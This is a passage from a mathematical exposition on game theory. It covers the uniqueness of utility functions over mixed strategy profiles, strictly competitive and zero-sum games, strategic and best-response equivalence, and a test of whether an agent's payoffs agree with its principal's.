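Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found a short way to do this for two players. They studied games between opponents, but their theorem applies to any two payoff tables $u$ and $v$ that rank all mixed strategy profiles in the same order. The proof has four steps.

First, $u$ and $v$ have the same best outcomes and the same worst outcomes. Suppose that $s$ is best under $u$ but not under $v$. Then some outcome $t$ has a higher payoff than $s$ under $v$ but not under $u$, so the two functions rank $s$ and $t$ differently, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for the worst outcomes. So if one function is constant, the other is too, and they differ only by a constant. From here on, we assume that neither is constant.

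Second, we rescale both functions so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$u'(s)=\frac{u(s)-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}},\qquad v'(s)=\frac{v(s)-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}.$$

These are positive affine transformations, so they change no preferences. It is enough to prove that $u'$ and $v'$ are equal at every outcome.

Third, we choose a best outcome $\overline{s}$ and a worst outcome $\underline{s}$, and build a path of profiles between them. In the profile $\sigma_p$, each player plays her part of $\overline{s}$ with probability $p$ and her part of $\underline{s}$ otherwise. The expected value of $u'$ is 0 at $p=0$ and 1 at $p=1$. It is continuous in $p$, so it takes every value from 0 to 1.

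Finally, let $d(s)=v'(s)-u'(s)$, and let $s^*$ be an outcome where $d$ is largest in size, whether positive or negative. Suppose that $d(s^*)$ is not zero. By the first step, $d$ is zero at every best and every worst outcome, so $s^*$ is neither, and $u'(s^*)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Some $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 therefore makes the expected value of $u'$ at $\sigma_p$ equal to $u'(s^*)$. A player with utility function $u'$ is indifferent between $\sigma_p$ and $s^*$. Since $v'$ expresses the same preferences, its expected value at $\sigma_p$ must also equal $v'(s^*)$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

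$$\sum_s \sigma_p(s)\,d(s)=d(s^*),$$

where $\sigma_p(s)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ under $\sigma_p$.

But this is impossible. The left side is an average of the differences at the outcomes, and none of these differences is larger in size than $d(s^*)$. The profile produces $\overline{s}$, where the difference is zero, with probability at least $p^2>0$, so the average must be smaller in size than $d(s^*)$. Hence $d$ is zero everywhere and $u'=v'$. Undoing the rescaling gives $v=a\,u+b$, with $a=(v_{\max}-v_{\min})/(u_{\max}-u_{\min})$.

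P4 and P5 illustrate the argument. Their payoffs have the same range, so they need no rescaling. They differ by 3 at (A,B), by 1 at (B,A) and not at all at the other two outcomes, so the proof uses (A,B). P4 gets 4 there, and also gets 4 on average when each car independently takes route A with a probability of about 28%. At that profile, (A,B) and (B,A) each have a probability of about 20%, so the average difference between the passengers' payoffs is about 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. P5 therefore gets about 4.8 from the profile and 7 from (A,B), and prefers (A,B), while P4 is indifferent between them.

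The proof uses very few of the comparisons it assumes. For each outcome between the best and the worst, it needs only one profile on the path that the player finds exactly as good. For P4, these outcomes are (A,B) and (B,A). Anybody who prefers (A,A) to (B,B) and shares both of P4's indifferences has the same preferences as P4 over all profiles and all lotteries. Independent players can produce only a small subset of the lotteries, but comparisons within that subset are enough to determine the whole utility function.

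### More than two players

Adler and colleagues prove the theorem only for two players. The following extension to $n$ players is not in their paper but needs only a small change to their argument.

Suppose each player whose strategy differs between $\overline{s}$ and $\underline{s}$ plays her part of $\overline{s}$ with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. If there are $k$ such players, the profile produces $\overline{s}$ with probability $p^k$. Expected utility along the path is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $k$. It is still continuous and goes from 0 to 1, so for every outcome $s^*$ strictly between the best and the worst, some $p$ gives an expected utility equal to the utility of $s^*$. The average difference at $\sigma_p$ is at most $(1-p^k)$ times the largest difference, so it is again too small. The contradiction only requires the margin $p^k$ to be positive,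 even if it is tiny, such as about one in a million when $k = 20$ and $p = 1/2$.

Along the path $\sigma_p$, an outcome can have more than one indifference probability. This can't happen in the usual proof, because in a gamble between the best and the worst outcome, a higher chance of the best is always better. Suppose four players can each press a button, and somebody's payoff is 1 if exactly one or all four of them press it, and 0 otherwise. Let the best outcome be the one in which all press, and the worst the one in which nobody does. If each player presses with probability 25%, the expected payoff is about 0.43. It falls to about 0.31 at 50%, then rises to 1 at 100%. An outcome worth 0.4 to that person would therefore match the path at more than one value of $p$. The proof still works because it needs only one such value.

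### A proof with polynomials

Adler and colleagues also give an algebraic proof. For two profiles $\sigma$ and $\tau$, let $f_u=u(\sigma)-u(\tau)$ be the difference in expected utility. This is a polynomial in the players' probabilities. For the first car it is $6p+2q-5pq$ minus the same expression in the probabilities of $\tau$. The sign of $f_u$ shows which profile the player prefers, so if $u$ and $v$ express the same preferences, $f_u$ and $f_v$ always have the same sign.

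Since $f_u$ and $f_v$ always have the same sign, their sum is zero only where both are zero. Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a theorem that connects the zeros of polynomials with their factors, then implies that $f_u$ is a multiple of $f_u+f_v$. It must be a constant multiple, because $f_u$ can't be factored into non-constant polynomials. The same holds for $f_v$, so $f_v=a\,f_u$ for some constant $a$, which is positive because the signs match. If we hold $\tau$ fixed and let $\sigma$ vary, we get $v=a\,u+b$.

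The claim that $f_u$ does not factor needs an argument, because differences often do factor, as in $x^2-y^2=(x-y)(x+y)$. Such factorings are impossible here because each outcome uses one strategy from each player, so a player's expected utility never contains the square of a probability. Adler and colleagues also need a footnote to apply the Nullstellensatz, which requires more than knowing which probabilities make the polynomial zero. The proof by the largest difference is more elementary, and it identifies which comparisons the result depends on.

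### Mixing one player's strategy at a time

Both of these proofs start from two payoff tables. More than thirty years earlier, Fishburn's *Axioms for expected utility in n-person games* (1976) started from preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Mixing two mixed strategy profiles can give a lottery that no profile produces, so Fishburn gives axioms for preferences over the profiles themselves. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when she ranks profiles by expected utility, and her utility function is then unique up to a positive affine transformation.

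Fishburn's uniqueness result covers any number of players, so it already implied the theorem of Adler and colleagues. They don't cite it and write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had proved the claim about opponents.

Even someone who maximises expected utility would violate the old independence axiom if two profiles were mixed by averaging each player's probabilities. The first car gets 3 from (A,A). It also gets 3 if it tosses a fair coin to choose its route while the second car takes route B. In the average of these two profiles, the first car takes route A with probability 75% and the second with probability 50%, which gives the first car 4.5 + 1 − 1.875 = 3.625. By independence, the average of two equally good profiles should be exactly as good as they are, so it should also give 3.

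The term $-5pq$ in the car's expected utility causes the discrepancy, because it bends the graph when both probabilities change at once. If only one changes, the graph is a straight line. Functions that are linear in each player's probabilities while the other players' probabilities stay fixed are called *multilinear*.

*Mixture axioms in linear and multilinear utility theories* (Fishburn and Roberts, 1978) therefore mixes only profiles that differ in a single player's strategy. *On Continuity of Separately Convex Preferences and Correspondences* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanik, 2023) states the resulting axioms for $n$ players. The ranking must be complete and transitive, as before, and satisfy two further conditions.

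*Separate independence* applies to four profiles $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$, where $x$ and $z$ differ only in one player's strategy, and so do $y$ and $w$, though the player may be different. If the person prefers $x$ to $y$ and is indifferent between $z$ and $w$, she must prefer a mixture of $x$ and $z$ to a mixture of $y$ and $w$ in the same proportions. In the two-car game, let $x$ be (A,B), $y$ be (B,A), and $z$ and $w$ both be (B,B). The first car prefers (A,B) to (B,A), so it must also prefer tossing a coin while the second car takes route B, which gives it 3, to taking route B while the second car tosses a coin, which gives it 1.

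The defence of this axiom resembles that of ordinary independence. If both coins land heads, the person gets something better in the first case, and if both land tails, the two cases are equally good. The axiom assumes that she doesn't care who tosses the coin. Someone who minds depending on another driver's coin toss, but not on her own, could violate it.

*Separate continuity* likewise applies to changes in one player's strategy. If the person prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, and if $x$ and $z$ differ only in one player's strategy, then some mixture of $x$ and $z$ is better than $y$ and another is worse.

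Ghosh and colleagues prove that continuity for one player at a time guarantees continuity for all of them together if preferences are complete and transitive, and move in only one direction as a single player shifts probability from one strategy to another. For functions of two numbers in general, continuity in each number separately is not enough. The function $2xy/(x^2+y^2)$, with the value 0 at the origin, is 0 on both axes, so it is continuous there in $x$ and in $y$ separately. But on the diagonal it is 1 everywhere except the origin, where it drops to 0. This function doesn't meet the one-direction condition, because with $x$ held fixed above zero it first rises and then falls as $y$ increases from zero.

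Continuity has consequences in games that it does not have for one person choosing alone. As the penny gamble showed, somebody who violates it may still have orderly preferences, represented by a ranked list of utility functions instead of a single one. Fishburn's earlier paper, *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, showed that such preferences can cause trouble in games, contrary to what game theorists had long assumed. In its example, two players each choose Left or Right. Player 1 wants the highest possible chance that both choose Left. If two profiles are tied on that, she prefers the one with the higher chance that both choose Right. Player 2's preferences are exactly opposite.

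If there is any chance that player 2 chooses Left, player 1 should always choose Left. Player 2 should then always choose Right. That leaves player 1 with no chance of achieving her first aim, so she should always choose Right as well. Player 2 should respond by always choosing Left, which starts the cycle again. The game therefore has no *Nash equilibrium*, a profile in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. With ordinary utilities, every finite game has one in mixed strategies. Fishburn concludes that very little of the standard theory holds without continuity. He also expects this not to trouble some readers, because they see nothing wrong with the axiom.

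### Infinitely many strategies

A seller who can charge any price has infinitely many pure strategies, so a mixed strategy may have infinite expected utility, which can't happen in a finite game. For example, if the payoffs are 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each adds 1 to the expected utility. One remedy is to assume that payoffs never exceed some limit. In *Multilinear Expected Utility* (1980), Fishburn gives axioms that don't require this assumption. He lets each player choose from a specified collection of distributions, which must contain all mixtures of its members. The axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value is finite at every permitted profile and ranks the profiles in order of preference. This function may be unbounded, even when some permitted strategies spread their probability over infinitely many choices.

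*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves uniqueness for two players whenever each player's strategy set is convex, whether finite-dimensional or not, and the payoffs are linear in each player's strategy separately. One proof relies on Fishburn and Roberts, and another needs only the finite theorem for games with three strategies per player.

The second proof uses the theorem for finite games. The theorem is about players with opposite preferences, but reversing the sign of one player's payoffs gives two utility functions $u$ and $v$ that rank all profiles the same way. Any three profiles use at most three strategies for each player, so we can treat those strategies as the pure strategies of a finite game. The finite theorem then gives constants $a$ and $b$ such that $v=a\,u+b$ at all three profiles. Now suppose we fix two profiles at which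 $u$ differs and vary the third. The two fixed profiles already determine $a$ and $b$, so the same constants work for every profile.

Khan and colleagues obtain, as special cases, both the earlier theorem of Adler and colleagues and Raimondo's 2023 theorem for players who each choose a number between 0 and 1 and have continuous payoffs. The argument about three profiles does not depend on there being two players. Combined with the $n$-player extension of the finite proof, it also covers $n$ players with infinitely many strategies, although Khan and colleagues do not discuss this case.

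### Strictly competitive games

A two-player game is *strictly competitive* if one player prefers one strategy profile to another exactly when the other player has the reverse preference. *Zero-sum games*, in which the two payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, are strictly competitive. If the condition covers mixed strategy profiles, the uniqueness theorem implies that every strictly competitive game is zero-sum for some choice of payoff scales.

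If the players have opposite preferences over independently mixed strategies, their utility functions $u$ and $w$ must satisfy $w=-a\,u+b$ with $a$ positive, just as for opposite preferences over lotteries. Subtracting $b$ from the second player's payoffs and dividing by $a$ leaves $-u$, which makes the game zero-sum. The constants depend only on each player's highest and lowest payoffs. *General Matching Games* (2025) uses this to convert strictly competitive games to zero-sum form in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table, since finding those four payoffs requires reading the whole table.

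Robert Aumann asserted the equivalence in a 1987 survey of game theory, and Luce and Raiffa had relied on it in their textbook thirty years earlier. Adler and colleagues complain that neither gives a proof. They add that other authors prove only a result that is easier because it assumes much more, namely that the players have opposite preferences over all lotteries. Two players who randomise independently never face most of those lotteries, so their choices could not reveal whether the assumption holds.

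A weaker definition applies the condition only to pure strategies. Apt uses it in *Strictly Competitive Games*, a textbook-style chapter, and illustrates it with the following game, in which Row chooses T or B and Column chooses L, M or R.

| | (T,L) | (T,M) | (T,R) | (B,L) | (B,M) | (B,R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's payoff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Column's payoff | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

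Row's ranking of the six outcomes is the reverse of Column's, so the game is strictly competitive in pure strategies, but it isn't once the players can randomise. At (T,M), Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. Suppose Row plays B while Column plays L with probability 49% and M with probability 51%. Row then gets 0.49 × 6 + 0.51 × 2 = 3.96, and Column gets 0.51 × 5 = 2.55, so both prefer (T,M). The same is true whenever Column's probability of L is between 40% and 50%.

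Column's payoff of 0 at (B,L) causes this. The two players' payoffs add up to 6 there and to 7 at the other five outcomes. If Column got 1 at (B,L) instead, the order of the outcomes would stay the same, but Column would get 3.04 from the mixture and prefer it to (T,M), the opposite of Row's preference. Subtracting 7 from all of Column's payoffs would then make the game zero-sum.

The players of this game also have a reason to randomise. Apt proves that a finite strictly competitive game has an equilibrium in pure strategies exactly when, for each player, the highest payoff she can guarantee herself equals the lowest payoff her opponent can hold her to. Row can guarantee herself 3 by playing T, but the lowest payoff Column can hold her to is 4, by playing M, so no pure equilibrium exists. In the only mixed equilibrium, Row plays T with probability 5/6, and Column plays L and M with probabilities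 40% and 60%. Row gets 3.6 and Column gets about 3.33. If Row always played T and Column played L and M with probabilities 35% and 65%, Row would get 3.65 and Column 3.35, so both would be better off. This could not happen in a game that is strictly competitive over mixed strategy profiles, where any change that helps one player hurts the other.

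## What a player's choices in a game reveal

The proofs for mixed strategy profiles use comparisons that no player makes just by playing. If the second car takes route A, the first car chooses between (A,A) and (B,A), which differ only in its own route. It never chooses between (A,A) and (A,B), because the second car decides which of those happens.

The formula for the first car's expected utility, where the two cars take route A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, shows what we lose:

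$$6p+2q-5pq=(6-5q)\,p+2q.$$

The first car controls only $p$, so the final $2q$ cancels whenever the car compares two of its strategies. Without that term, its payoffs would be 1 at (A,A), 6 at (A,B) and 0 at both (B,A) and (B,B). A car with these payoffs would choose its route as the original does. But if it took the beachfront, it wouldn't care which route the other car took, while the original would prefer to have the beachfront to itself.

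### Strategic equivalence

Two utility functions $u$ and $v$ for player $i$ are *strategically equivalent* if

$$v(s)=a\,u(s)+c(s^{-i})$$

at every outcome $s$, where $a$ is greater than zero and $s^{-i}$ is the other players' part of $s$. The added amount $c$ may differ from one combination of the others' strategies to the next, but it can't depend on what player $i$ does. A positive affine transformation is the special case in which $c$ is the same everywhere.

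A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility she can get against what the others are doing. Strategically equivalent functions always have the same best responses. To prove this, let the others play any mixed strategies, and let $\sigma^{-i}(s^{-i})$ be the resulting probability of $s^{-i}$. If player $i$ plays the mixed strategy $x$, her expected utility under $v$ is

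$$v(x,\sigma^{-i})=a\,u(x,\sigma^{-i})+\sum_{s^{-i}}\sigma^{-i}(s^{-i})\,c(s^{-i}).$$

Her own probabilities add up to one, so they drop out of the last sum. If she switches from $x$ to another strategy $y$, that sum stays the same, and therefore

$$v(x,\sigma^{-i})-v(y,\sigma^{-i})=a\,\big(u(x,\sigma^{-i})-u(y,\sigma^{-i})\big).$$

So $u$ and $v$ rank all her strategies in the same order whatever the other players do, and therefore give her the same best responses. If this holds for every player, the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

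Two tables are strategically equivalent exactly when a player's gains from switching between their own strategies in one table are all the same positive multiple of the corresponding gains in the other (Morris and Ui, *Best Response Equivalence*, 2003). The first car gains 1 by taking route A instead of route B if the other car is on route A, and 6 if it isn't. P1 gains 10 and 60, which are both ten times the car's gains, so P1 and the car are strategically equivalent. P3 gains 1 and 10, which are different multiples of the car's gains, so P3 and the car are not strategically equivalent.

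Game theorists often use "positive affine transformation" for this wider class, in which the added amount may vary with the opponents' strategies. Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer do so in a 2024 version of the paper on game transformations. Morris and Ui call the relation von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness theorem allows only a single added constant. Whether positive affine transformations "do not change preferences" therefore depends on which class the writer means. If the added amount varies, the claim is true of a player's preferences over her own strategies but generally false of her preferences over outcomes.

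*Decomposition of games* describes a way to split any game into three components. One is the *nonstrategic* component, the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the other players' strategies. We can change this component freely, and the resulting game will be strategically equivalent to the original.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table shows Row's original payoffs and her payoffs after subtracting 5 whenever Column cooperates. Row's choice is written first in each outcome.

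| | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row, original | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Row, changed | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(Row might have the changed payoffs because she has promised to pay Column 5 if he cooperates.)

In both versions, Row gains 2 by defecting if Column cooperates and 1 if he defects, so she defects whatever she expects him to do. But the original Row wants Column to cooperate, since that raises her payoff from 0 to 3 if she cooperates and from 1 to 5 if she defects. The changed Row wants him to defect. The change turns mutual cooperation from her second-best outcome into her worst, and mutual defection from her second-worst into her best.

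Row's choices are the same whatever amount we subtract, not just 5. If we subtract less than 3, she still wants Column to cooperate in every case, and if we subtract more than 4, she always wants him to defect. So we can't tell from her choices whether she wants his cooperation.

If we make the same change to Column's payoffs, both players get −2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection, and 0 if only one defects. Their payoffs are equal at every outcome, so the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous example of a conflict between individual and common interest, is strategically equivalent to a game with no conflict. Games that are strategically equivalent to one with identical payoffs for all players are called *weighted potential games*. Morris and Ui note that many results about them use only the fact that their best responses match those of the identical-payoff game.

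We can also turn some games into zero-sum ones without changing either player's best responses. Suppose Row and Column each show heads or tails, and Row gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, while Column gets the opposite. If we add 10 to Column's payoff whenever Row shows heads, the game is no longer strictly competitive, because Row is indifferent between two heads and two tails while Column gets 9 from two heads and −1 from two tails. But every best response stays the same, and the only equilibrium is still for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial studied these "strategically zero-sum" games in 1978. They are useful in practice because equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are easy to compute. Tewolde and Conitzer credit Moulin and Vial with an early version of the theorem that strategic equivalence preserves best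 responses.

### Same best responses without strategic equivalence

A player's best responses do not always determine her payoffs up to strategic equivalence, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. If we change Row's payoffs from defecting to 4 when Column cooperates and 9 when he defects, and leave her payoffs from cooperating at 3 and 0, her gains from defecting become 1 and 9 instead of 2 and 1. The new gains are not proportional to the old ones, but she still always defects, because defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating, which means that it is better whatever the other player does. We can therefore learn only the signs of her gains from her choices.

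Tewolde and Conitzer discuss an example by Liu (1996) of an obstacle other than dominance. Row has three strategies and Column has two, L and R.

| Row's strategy | First version: L | First version: R | Second version: L | Second version: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Row's best responses are the same in both versions. Strategy 1 is best if Column plays L with probability at least 2/3, strategy 2 is best if that probability is at most 1/3, and strategy 3 is best in between. Switching from strategy 3 to strategy 1 also changes Row's payoff by the same amounts in both versions, 2 against L and −4 against R. But switching from strategy 3 to strategy 2 changes it by −4 against L and 2 against R in the first version and by half as much, −2 and 1, in the second, so multiplying the first version's payoff changes by a single factor can't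 give the second version's changes for both switches.

A choice between strategies 1 and 2 would reveal the difference. If Column plays L with probability 52%, strategy 1 is worth 3.12 in both versions, while strategy 2 is worth 2.88 in the first and 3.44 in the second. Row never has to make this choice, because strategy 3 gives her 4.

Morris and Ui prove that this is the general pattern. They call two games *better-response equivalent* if, for every belief about the other players' strategies, each player ranks any two of her own strategies the same way in both games. If no strategy is strictly dominated, and the payoffs avoid certain coincidences that almost no payoff table contains, such as exact ties between payoffs, then better-response equivalent games are also strategically equivalent. This is because a belief under which two strategies tie in expected payoff fixes the ratio of the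 gains to the losses from switching between them. In Liu's example, strategies 1 and 3 tie when L has probability 2/3, so the gain against L must be half the loss against R. If one strategy strictly dominates the other, they never tie, so the ratio is not fixed.

*Best-response equivalence* is the weaker condition that the players' best responses agree. Again leaving coincidences aside, it requires the gains to be proportional only for pairs of strategies that tie for best at some belief, and the factor may differ from pair to pair. In one of Morris and Ui's examples, a player can make either of two bets on what her opponent does, or play a safe strategy that always gives 0. Whenever one bet is worth taking, the other has a negative expected payoff. We can therefore multiply the stakes of one bet by a million without changing any best response. Morris and Ui add that such gaps always exist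 in games with diminishing marginal returns.

### Rules that work for every game

Tewolde and Conitzer show that, beyond strategic equivalence, there are no useful *separable* transformations of payoffs that leave behaviour unchanged, although Liu's example might suggest that useful transformations exist. They fix the number of players and the strategies, with at least two players and at least two strategies each. A separable transformation then applies a function to each player's payoff at each outcome, and the function can differ between players and between outcomes. The functions can be arbitrary. For example, one might cube the payoff at (A,A) while another replaces the payoff at (A,B) with its sign.

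Their theorem is that three conditions on a separable transformation are equivalent:

- It leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged in every game with these players and strategies.
- It leaves every player's best responses unchanged in every such game.
- For each player, it multiplies all payoffs by one positive number and adds an amount that depends only on the other players' pure strategies.

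The words "in every game" matter because a rule can preserve best responses in one game but not in another. The separable rule that turns Liu's first table into his second adds 2 to Row's payoff if she plays strategy 2 against L, and subtracts 1 if she plays it against R. This preserves best responses in that game. But if we apply the same rule to a game where Row always gets 0, strategy 2 becomes her only best response to L, although she was indifferent before.

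The proof begins with games in which all payoffs are constant. Every profile is then a Nash equilibrium and must remain one after the transformation. So the functions applied to a player's payoffs can't depend on her own strategy; otherwise she would switch to the strategy whose function gives her the highest payoff. Next, give everyone except player $i$ a constant payoff. The other players are then indifferent among their strategies, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when player $i$ plays a best response. A transformation that preserves all equilibria must therefore preserve her best responses.

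Now suppose an opponent plays L and R with equal probability, and let $h_L$ and $h_R$ be the functions applied to the player's payoffs in the two cases. One of her strategies gives her $z$ against L and $w'$ against R, and all her others give $w$ and $z'$. The first of these is a best response exactly when $z+w'\ge w+z'$, or equivalently when $z-w\ge z'-w'$. It has to be a best response under the same conditions after the transformation, so

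$$z-w\ge z'-w'\quad\text{exactly when}\quad h_L(z)-h_L(w)\ge h_R(z')-h_R(w').$$

Because this holds for all values of the four payoffs, both functions are increasing, and equal steps in payoff become equal steps after the transformation, wherever they start and whichever strategy the opponent plays. An increasing function with this property is a straight line. The lines for L and R must have the same slope, but their heights can differ, so the added amount may vary with the opponents' strategies.

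The restriction to separable transformations is also necessary. One non-separable procedure repeatedly finds strictly dominated strategies and replaces their payoffs with a large negative number. It isn't separable because whether it changes an entry depends on other entries in the payoff table. The procedure preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, because nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy in equilibrium, but it can change best responses to strategies that nobody would play.

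Morris and Ui study what two particular games with the same best responses have in common. That question is outside the scope of Tewolde and Conitzer's theorem. In the earlier version of the paper, Tewolde reports trying and failing to derive the theorem from Morris and Ui's results, which require conditions on the payoffs that can't be assumed in a rule for every game.

### Three or more players

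We can quickly check whether two given tables are strategically equivalent by solving a system of linear equations. Checking whether they have the same best responses is harder. Liu found an efficient method for two players, but Tewolde and Conitzer prove that with three players the problem is co-NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

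Finding out whether a strategy is ever a best response means searching over the opponents' mixed strategies, which is difficult when the opponents randomise independently. With a single opponent, we only need to solve linear inequalities. With two, their probabilities multiply and the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. The problem would be easy again if the opponents could correlate their choices, because a strategy is a best response to some correlated behaviour exactly when no mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

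Tewolde and Conitzer prove the hardness by building a game from a known hard problem. Given two groups of points with links between them, the problem is to find $K$ points in each group such that every chosen point in one group is linked to every chosen point in the other. In the game, two opponents each pick a point from their own group, possibly at random. Player 1 has one strategy of interest and others that sometimes do better. Some do better if an opponent puts too much probability on one point, so the strategy of interest can be a best response only if each opponent spreads probability over at least $K$ points. The rest do better if the opponents both put significant probability on points that aren't linked. The strategy of interest is therefore a best response to some pair of opponents' mixed strategies exactly when the required points exist.

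We can find out whether a strategy is ever a best response by comparing two games. The second game is a copy of the first, except that the strategy's payoff is always lower than any payoff in the original. The strategy is therefore never a best response in the copy, so the two games have the same best responses exactly when it is never a best response in the original.

Nash equilibria are an even worse basis for comparing games. Tewolde and Conitzer cite a 2008 proof by Ye Du that deciding whether two games have the same set of Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard, even for two-player games.

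### Preferences behind the choices

Peter Hammond argued in a 2005 paper on utility invariance that strategic decisions depend on the players' preferences, not on the numbers that represent them. According to Tewolde, Hammond applied the uniqueness theorem for lotteries and concluded that utility functions that represent the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation. Tewolde regards the theorem on transformations as a generalisation of this result, because a rule that preserves preferences also preserves best responses, but a rule that preserves best responses may not preserve preferences.

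The conclusion is right for preferences that rank whole profiles, and the added amount is then a single constant. But Tewolde describes the preferences as a player's preferences over her own strategies, given what the others do. If we apply the uniqueness theorem once for each choice by the opponents, we get a separate scale and a separate constant each time, and nothing so far guarantees that the scales are equal. For example, whatever Column does, Row has the same preferences over her own mixed strategies whether her gains from defecting are 2 and 1 or 1 and 9, but the two tables aren't even strategically equivalent.

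Root and Sadler (2026) find a similar gap in games on networks when they ask whether a player's utility can be written as a sum with one term for each opponent. One of their conditions is that each opponent's influence on her choice between two actions doesn't depend on what the other opponents do. Under this condition, such a sum can represent her preferences over her own actions. For the sum to represent her preferences over whole profiles, her preferences about each opponent's action must also be independent of what the other opponents do. For example, a guest might gain 1 from going to a party for each of her two friends who goes, and get another 10 if both friends go, whether or not she does. Her gain from going is a sum with one term for each friend, but how much she wants one friend to go depends on whether the other goes.

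An experimenter might find out more by restricting a player's options, but this could also change how the other players act. If we took away strategy 3 in Liu's example, Row would have to choose between 1 and 2, but Column might then expect something different from her and change his own strategy. To avoid this problem, Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* adopts Pierpaolo Battigalli's suggestion of adding an exact copy of the player, who bets on how the others will play but can't affect what happens to any of them. We can then vary the copy's options freely without giving anyone else a reason to act differently.

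The copy can also choose between consequences that the player herself could never choose between. For example, we could offer Row's copy either what Row gets from mutual cooperation or what she gets from mutual defection. The copy would choose the first with the original payoffs and the second with the changed ones. This requires delivering those consequences without anybody cooperating or defecting, which may be impossible if Row cares about the act itself. The copy is also a theoretical device, so we would still need a reason to think that a real subject shares Row's preferences.

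In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen denies that choices define payoffs in games, and considers it misleading to suppose that an experimental procedure could discover them. On his view, payoffs represent preferences that players have independently of their choices. The two versions of Row support at least his claim that choices don't define payoffs. If Row's choices in the game defined her payoffs, there would be no fact about whether she wants Column to cooperate.

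### An agent that can influence the others

Suppose Row is an agent with the changed payoffs, and her principal has the original ones. As long as the players choose simultaneously and Row can't affect what Column does, Row defects, as the principal would have done in her place. We could watch her play this game against any number of opponents and never see a choice that the principal would have made differently.

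Suppose Column now sees Row's choice before making his own. If she defects, he always defects too, and if she cooperates, he cooperates 90% of the time. The principal wants Row to cooperate, because the principal then gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, compared with 1 if she defects. Row defects, because she gets 1 from defecting and an average of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 from cooperating. She would defect however likely Column was to return her cooperation, while the principal wants her to cooperate whenever that chance is above one third.

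The proof that strategic equivalence preserves best responses relies on the expected value of $c$ being the same for all of Row's strategies, so that it cancels. The proof fails when her choice changes the probabilities of Column's strategies, because that changes the expected value of $c$ too. It also gives her a reason to influence Column that her principal doesn't share. If she could persuade Column not to cooperate while she defects, she would gain 1 and her principal would lose 4.

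An agent whose best responses match the principal's can still get the principal a worse result if it can announce its choice before the game. Suppose the agent and another player each choose A or B, and the principal gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. The agent's payoffs are the same except that they are 2 lower whenever the other player chooses A, so the agent gets 0 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. This doesn't change the agent's best responses, and both outcomes are equilibria if the other player also wants to match. But if the agent can announce a choice in advance, it will announce B and keep to it, and the other player's best response is to choose B too. The principal then gets 1 instead of 2, even though the agent's choice was also a best response under the principal's payoffs.

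## An exact test of agreement between principal and agent

Watching an agent play a game may not show whether it agrees with its principal. If we have both payoff tables, though, a little arithmetic settles the question. (In practice somebody usually has to infer the payoffs first, which is a separate problem.)

Let $u$ be the agent's utility function and $v$ the principal's. By the uniqueness theorem, they rank all mixed strategy profiles the same way exactly when $v=a\,u+b$ at every outcome, for some positive $a$ and some $b$. To find the only candidates for $a$ and $b$, pick two outcomes $x$ and $y$ that the agent values differently and solve

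$$a=\frac{v(x)-v(y)}{u(x)-u(y)},\qquad b=v(x)-a\,u(x).$$

If $a$ is zero or negative, the agent and the principal disagree about $x$ and $y$ themselves. If $a$ is positive, the next step is to check whether $a\,u+b$ equals the principal's payoff at each of the other outcomes. One mismatch proves that they disagree about some mixed strategies, because no other $a$ and $b$ fit the first two outcomes.

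The first car's payoffs at (A,B) and (B,B) are 6 and 0. P1 has 53 and −7 there, so $a$ = 60/6 = 10 and $b$ = −7. P1's payoffs were made from the car's with this same rule, so it also fits the other two outcomes, and P1 passes. P2 has 2 and 3, so $a$ is −1/6, and P2 fails because $a$ is negative. P3 has 10 and 0, so $a$ is 5/3 and $b$ is 0. The rule gives 5 at (A,A), where P3 has 3, so P3 fails even though it ranks the four sure outcomes as the car does.

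The test gives the same verdict whichever two outcomes we start from, but the mismatches can appear in different places. Starting from (A,A) and (B,A), where P3's payoffs equal the car's, we get $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the only mismatch is at (A,B). Starting from (A,B) and (B,B), we found two mismatches, neither of them at (A,B). So we can't judge how serious the disagreement is from the number of mismatches or their location.

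Constant utilities need separate treatment. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, there is no suitable pair to start from, and the formula for $a$ would divide by zero. The agent and the principal then have the same preferences only if the principal is indifferent too. An indifferent agent never wants anything the principal doesn't want, but it also has no reason to avoid the principal's worst outcome.

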